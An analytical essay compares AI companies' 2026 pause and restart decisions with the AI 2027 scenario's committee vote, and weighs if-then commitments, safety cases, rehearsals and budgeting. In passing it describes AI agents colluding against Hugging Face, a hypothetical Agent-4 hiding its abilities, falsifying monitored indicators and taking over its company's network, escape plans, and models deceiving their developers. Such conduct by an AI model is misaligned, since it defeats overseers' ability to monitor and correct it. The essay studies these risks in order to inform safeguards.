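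A joint pause by the American companies might have sacrificed less of their lead than Bessent assumed. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued in November that American developers could stop for a month without losing the lead to China. He first claimed that *AI 2027* had wrongly put Chinese models one to three months behind, but another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind only after it steals Agent-2. The six-month figure was close by one index of capabilities, on which a Chinese model released on 23 October matched a level that an American model had first passed on 23 April. With a gap of that size, a month's pause would need a few American companies to agree, but no treaty.

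### The restart on 28 August

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that the current version had reached the Critical level. The restart is the decision in the table closest to what the Oversight Committee votes on, because it settled whether work on a more capable successor would continue. OpenAI mentioned it in one sentence of a post mainly about safeguards for users.

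The pauses and releases of 2026 strongly support the objection that companies race through many small approvals. OpenAI cleared its workloads individually, and each clearance could be reasonable without anyone considering the programme as a whole. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about training environments as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Diane Vaughan described a similar habit among shuttle engineers. Anthropic has since tightened its rules for dismissing warnings.

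But the record also shows the opposite of drift, because thresholds and incidents interrupted the routine several times and staff then had to justify resuming. In the February rollback and the April freeze, people responded to small signs before any public scandal. However, the companies did not add up the small risks and ask whether the total was acceptable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei is committed to the view that competent work and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Developers who hold this view may not think they need to recognise a single moment to slow down, because they expect safety to come from making many decisions well. Lifland disagrees, and thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. The dispute over branch points is therefore partly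 a dispute about alignment. Small steps are the right way to proceed if careful engineering is enough, but otherwise they let developers continue without ever asking whether to slow down.

### Which date would a historian choose?

Many people announced a turning point in 2026, which counts against the claim that only someone who knows the ending can recognise one. But they disagreed about which moment it was. Axios identified it as the summer's calls for a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's leaders and others greeted Astra as the arrival of AGI, while Pachocki wrote three days after its release that no company could responsibly continue at full speed "for much longer". In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause, predicting that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it realistic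 but unlikely that humanity would pass the point of no return in 2027.

Nobody can yet say which of these decisions was right, because nobody knows how things will turn out. If they turn out badly, the fatal choice might seem to be the restart on 28 August, the dropped pledge in February, or some approval that no outsider has heard of. If they turn out well, the same restart will probably look like sensible management. The companies have already begun to reassess their past decisions in light of what followed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

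Commentators who compared 2026 with *AI 2027* mostly did not ask whether any of the year's decisions resembled the scenario's committee vote. Abu Baker looked instead at the race with China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the pace of research instead and judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario.

### How far 2026 resembles October 2027

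The incidents were mostly conspicuous and the known decisions were explicit, but those decisions were partial and reversible, and each company made its own. The pauses were easier to reverse than what followed them. OpenAI could end a pause at any time, and the government showed that a company can withdraw a released model for weeks, but nobody can take back what a company learns from a finished training run or what its competitors learn from the product.

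The stakes were also far lower than in the scenario. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did work together against Hugging Face, but Hugging Face caught them. None of these systems was in a position to design its successor unsupervised, and a company that misjudged them could expect another chance. In the scenario, the committee facing Agent-4 has no incident to react to and no second chance, so good responses to clumsy systems are weak evidence of how the same people would respond to a careful one.

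Another difference is the speed of AI progress. METR's best estimate in November was that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a two-week pause gave up roughly four weeks of progress at the old rate. At OpenBrain's overall pace in September 2027, about 25 times normal, a two-week pause would lose almost a year of progress at the normal rate. A company that accepts the first loss may well refuse the second, and a rival would gain far more by continuing.

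The record is also biased, because it includes only decisions that somebody chose to publish. Companies announce pauses but have less reason to announce that a proposed pause was rejected. Anthropic described its February rollback six months later, in a post it wrote because of the July break-ins. Those break-ins involved a misconfigured connection in someone else's test environment, and without them the rollback might still be unknown outside the company.

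## Planning interventions with and without branch points

Nobody can tell in 2026 whether the next dangerous choice will resemble OpenAI's handling of Astra, which its managers knew was a decision, or its quiet restart of training on 28 August. Planners in governments, charities and AI companies have to commit money and staff before they find out. If the objections to *AI 2027*'s committee vote are even partly right, some of what they commit to preparing for such a vote will be wasted. But a branch point has three possible uses, and the objections weaken some more than others. Planners can use it to predict when a choice will come, to rehearse that choice, or as the model for a rule that requires somebody to choose.

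### Dates and conditions

Forecasts are least useful for planning when treated as predictions. Within eight months of publication, the median forecasts of three of *AI 2027*'s authors had moved two to four years later, so an official who had arranged staff and training for October 2027 would already have had to revise the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts as defence planners use a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare for the war without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal, and would be hard to handle unprepared. Sarma and colleagues add that a 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to an official on its own, because it doesn't show whether any action would change the figure.

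Richard Ngo gave the AI Futures Project similar advice about *AI 2040*, which the group had paid him to criticise. He recommended removing every date after the deal between America and China takes effect, because the pace from then on should depend on things nobody can predict, such as how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. The group kept the dates. Ngo's version would suit a planner better, because a condition such as "AI systems do more than half of AI research" is still useful if it is met three years later than forecast.

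Water managers have a well-developed method for planning by conditions. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, sets out the method and applies it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The planner first works out the conditions under which each measure, such as raising a dike, would stop meeting its objectives, and then which other measures could take over at that point. The result can be drawn like a metro map, with measures as lines and stations where the planner can change from one to another. The map has many such stations and no central fork. Finally, the planner chooses signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which to act. If the sea rises faster than expected, the next change comes decades sooner, but the planner can keep using the same map.

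A trigger has to leave enough time to build the next measure. Suppose a dike can cope with a 60-centimetre rise in sea level and its replacement takes twenty years to build. Work must start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres if the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, or 20 centimetres if it is rising by two.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for AI. Suppose a company needs eight months to build the security required against models with a certain level of hacking ability, and this ability doubles every four months. Work must then start when models reach a quarter of that level. If AI research speeds up until the ability doubles every month, work must start at 1/256 of that level, when the models would probably seem harmless. In a fast takeoff, work on the measures that take longest to build therefore has to begin without any trigger. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual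 assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They think some policies, such as help for displaced workers, can still wait for visible effects.

Haasnoot's method also assumes that no one is falsifying the indicators planners monitor. That is a safe assumption for sea level, but Agent-4 has every reason to hide its abilities and is in charge of the company's network. Adaptive pathways therefore suit the months around Agent-4 badly. They suit a gradual transition with rough but unfalsified measurements, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

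### Promises to stop

An if-then commitment attaches a promised response to a trigger. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

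His main example is an AI model that could advise a novice on building a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't store the model this securely should not keep it.

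Part of the attraction is political, since someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same promise. The sceptic can sign because they think the promise will require little more than some testing.

The promise is only as reliable as the test of whether a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run Karnofsky's ideal experiment, which would involve people making and releasing real weapons, so developers use easier tests and try to show that a model is still far from the tripwire. He recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when a model gets close. But he thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. If a company had promised to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have put the model below that threshold or well above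 it, depending on how the evaluators scored the cheating. A commitment therefore has to specify the scoring method, who applies it, and the default if the test fails, as well as the threshold.

The required response can also be vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the Critical level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks even during development. A group of company leaders recommends what would be sufficient, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Under this process, OpenAI judged its own safeguards for Astra.

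*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) leaves even more open. It would have countries agree to act when AI comes too close to escaping control, and would let the AI safety institutes of Britain, America, China and others set the threshold. A reader complained that it claimed to have a solution while postponing the crucial details. Leaving the threshold to specialists is reasonable if they have a deadline. Without one, governments could sign the treaty and put off the hardest question for as long as the institutes disagreed.

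According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind by December 2025, and twenty had promised to. Companies can also revise their policies. Karnofsky himself suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building something more capable. Anthropic's changed pause pledge works in much the same way. The clause is understandable, because a promise that only careful companies keep may let careless ones take the lead, but in a close race companies will nearly always be able to invoke it.

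One remedy is for a company to promise that any weakening of its rules will take effect only after six months. It could still learn from experience, but it couldn't change the rules to suit the model it was about to release. In *AI 2027*, less than six months pass between Agent-4 and superintelligence, so the rules in force in September would have applied throughout.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, asks what people would have promised in 2020, and suggests that they might have agreed to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretend to be aligned. Since models have now done or nearly done such things, the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument shows how far standards can drift, but nobody made that promise in 2020, and anyone who drafts it today knows what later models did. A company could avoid this hindsight by having its staff write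 down each January what would alarm them if it happened by December, and having outsiders read the list at the end of the year.

Even a precise and stable commitment would miss some of what happens at OpenBrain. Karnofsky thinks the approach is a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, and that people may handle these better by reacting to incidents as they notice them. His point supports the objection that a company can reach the race ending through routine approvals without setting off any tripwire, though he isn't discussing scenario forecasts.

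### Making somebody decide

A rule can also require a decision at set times, whether or not anyone has seen a warning sign. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

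On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed to extend this practice to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI behaviour at each new level of capability is harder to foresee than an aircraft's.

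Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes the case, covering how it trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate, and the team has to respond. The case goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

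This would have changed the restart of 28 August considerably. Someone would have had to argue that continuing was safe, someone else that it was unsafe, and three named people would have had to accept responsibility. Because the requirement applies to continuing, it can also cover a run that never ends. OpenBrain's continuous training in *AI 2027* has no start date at which to ask for permission, but a company can require a new case every month. In a fast takeoff, though, monthly reviews would be too infrequent.

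Giving each of the three reviewers a veto is stricter than deciding by majority vote. If each independently has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will do so only 50 percent of the time. If each also wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, vetoes would block about 27 percent of sound runs, and majority voting less than 3 percent. A company in a close race will notice that difference and may come to prefer reviewers who seldom object. The three also share an employer and a release schedule, so their judgements won't be independent.

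The dissent would address a failure that had already occurred. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* reports that months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them in order to meet release dates. Under the new procedure, someone would have had to answer such a warning in writing, although the people judging the answer might still have wanted to meet the release date.

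In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff as well, so that one layer of management doesn't hold them all. He would count an AI's attempt at something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

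The proposal covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal use and public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. This gap matters because the worried researchers in *AI 2027* want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 internally after its training has finished. By November OpenAI had gone further by using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reviews at those two points would have given OpenBrain an occasion to ask about Agent-4 without needing a leak.

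The restart on 1 October came three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. OpenAI was still putting them into practice, so the first large decision under them probably came before the procedure was complete.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose findings are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test claims about, for example, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their overseers. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

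A rule at one company does not bind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. If the companies agreed, they would all face the same check at roughly the same stage of development, which the separate pauses of 2026 did not achieve. But OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

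The main danger for any rule of this kind is that reviews become routine. The shuttle engineers whom Diane Vaughan studied also had formal reviews, and it was through them that they came to accept damaged seals. A reviewer who has approved thirty safety cases may read the thirty-first mainly to see what has changed since the last. Companies could guard against this by sometimes submitting a case with a planted flaw and recording whether anybody found it.

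### Rehearsals

People who have practised a decision should make it faster and with a better idea of their options. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The longest published record of such exercises is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It draws on the experience of people who ran Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about rivalry in AI, 43 times over four years.

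Some patterns recurred: races between the players made their world less stable, international agreements emerged but often proved fragile, weak cybersecurity changed who was ahead, and unexpected crises redirected the game. These lessons are useful for anyone who pictures the future as decided by a single vote, because they show how much can happen around an agreement. However, they come from the impressions of facilitators who also designed or ran the game.

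A few dozen games can't show that something is unlikely. Kokotajlo said that Wei Dai's quieter escape plans for Agent-4 had never come up in his group's exercises. If players would try such a plan in one game out of twenty, the chance of never seeing it in 25 games is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. For a plan they would try in one game out of ten, the chance is still about 7 percent. These figures also don't account for an AI more inventive than the players.

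A deeper weakness of these games is that the facilitator prompts players to decide. When the facilitator asks what OpenBrain will do next, players know they have a decision to make, and they already know the game is about dangerous AI. A manager approving a routine software change has neither cue. The games can therefore show what people might do at a decision point once someone has pointed it out, but they reveal very little about whether people would notice it themselves.

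A differently designed exercise could test that. The organisers might give each player a manager's inbox with forty ordinary-looking requests, three of which would be hard to reverse, such as letting an AI system guard its own network. Players could approve a request or refer it to a superior, and each referral would use up some of their time. If a team referred twelve requests, including all three dangerous ones, the organisers would learn that players could recognise the danger but also raised nine false alarms. If most teams caught only one, that would be better evidence for the objection than staged votes.

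### Writing the plan as a story

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policy proposals. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer has to say who acts, when, and how everyone else responds, which exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide.

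OpenAI's safety-case rule is a good candidate for testing in a scenario. If OpenBrain had adopted it before September 2027, it would have helped considerably, because the head of safety could have vetoed further training after the tense meetings about Agent-4 without waiting for press coverage or government action. But the chief executive might replace the head of safety, and the dissent would have to come from staff who can barely follow the research and might rely on Agent-4 for help. Writing the story therefore reveals two needs that are not obvious from the list of guidelines. The head of safety needs protection from dismissal, and the dissenters need tools that the suspect AI has not touched.

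Nothing in the method stops an author from making generous assumptions, which was in effect Friedman's complaint about *AI 2040*, the group's largest attempt to use it. Ngo's related doubt is that, because the scenario is an optimistic forecast, readers can't tell whether its authors included an event because they want it or because they think nothing better is feasible. Planners need to know this to decide whether to treat the event as a goal or a constraint.

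*AI 2040* also has a chart of options. Besides Plan A, the deal with China, these include Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length, and Plan D, in which companies keep racing. The chart lets readers compare whole strategies, which the two endings of *AI 2027* don't allow. Ngo objects that the chart and the text around it treat American and Chinese hostility as given. They mention starting with domestic regulation only briefly, although he thinks a treaty built on it would be sturdier. He worries that presenting a race as the default could help bring one about.

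Other readers found parts of Plan A that would be hard to undo. The plan requires AI companies to publish their algorithms, and one commenter noted that nobody could make them secret again if publishing them turned out to be a mistake. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, raised a similar concern about letting the stock of AI chips grow during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power and could be more dangerous than if there had been no deal. A reviewer replied that people would by then know more about alignment, which would reduce the risk. Either way, the chart's options are less separate than they look, because the world after a failed Plan A would differ from one that never tried it.

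The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, offers five scenarios with no central fork: a rapid takeoff, an arms race, a world dominated by a few large companies, successful diplomacy, and a plateau in AI progress. An official can take a proposal such as independent testing and ask whether it would help in each. This avoids making everything depend on one vote, and the plateau scenario reminds the reader that progress may stall. But the set doesn't show how one world could turn into another. Someone who wants to move from the arms race towards diplomacy has to work out which choice would do it, whereas a scenario with a branch point at least includes a possible answer.

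### The 40 percent line

Suppose a planner can pay either to prepare people for a vote like the one in October 2027 or to improve routine approvals. Preparation is worth 10 if a clear juncture comes and 1 if it doesn't. Better approvals are worth 4 if one comes and 5 if it doesn't. These illustrative values reflect the idea that good approvals help in either case, while preparing people for a vote is very useful if there is one and nearly useless otherwise.

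Let *p* be the probability of a clear juncture. Preparation has an expected value of 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Better approvals have an expected value of 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − *p*. Preparation therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 40 percent. At 20 percent, the expected values are 2.8 for preparation and 4.8 for better approvals. At 60 percent, they are 6.4 and 4.4.

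The threshold is sensitive to the assumed value of rehearsing. If rehearsing were worth only 5 in a real crisis, because the crisis looked nothing like the game, preparation would be the better choice only when *p* exceeded 80 percent. The published decisions of 2026 are too selective a record to determine *p*.

A rule can change *p*. If mandatory safety cases raised the chance of a clear juncture from 20 to 50 percent, the value of preparation would rise from 2.8 to 5.5, exceeding the 4.5 for better approvals. People who want to rehearse a vote therefore also have reason to support rules that make one more likely.

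The planner may also be able to fund both interventions, since the first part of a budget often buys the most useful things. Suppose half the money buys 70 percent of the benefit of each intervention. Splitting the budget evenly then gives 9.8 if a clear juncture comes (7 + 2.8) and 4.2 if it doesn't (0.7 + 3.5). This beats spending everything on approvals if *p* is above about 12 percent, and beats spending everything on preparation if *p* is below about 94 percent. On these assumptions, people who disagree strongly about branch points could agree on the same budget.

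Some measures help whichever way the choice comes:

| Intervention | If a clear juncture comes | If small approvals settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing a committee vote | Members know their powers and options | Little use |
| A running total of accepted risk | The committee sees what the company has already accepted | Somebody has to stop when the total reaches the limit |
| Tamper-proof records of what AI agents do | Both briefings rest on the same evidence | Reviewers can recheck earlier approvals |
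| Outside evaluators inside the company | The committee gets a second opinion | People with no release date to meet see routine choices |
| A tested way to pause and go back to an older model | A vote to slow down can take effect | Managers can undo a step cheaply |
| Protected channels for staff warnings | Doubts reach the committee without a leak | Somebody has to answer a warning about a single step |
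| Regular measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research | The committee knows how long it can wait | Managers know when to review more often |

Keeping a running total deals with the cumulative risk of many small steps. OpenAI's guidelines already include the tamper-proof records and a plan for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines a safety case. The order in which a company adopts these measures also matters. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have needed to set up its records, warning channels and means of going back before September, when Agent-4 took over the network all three would depend on.
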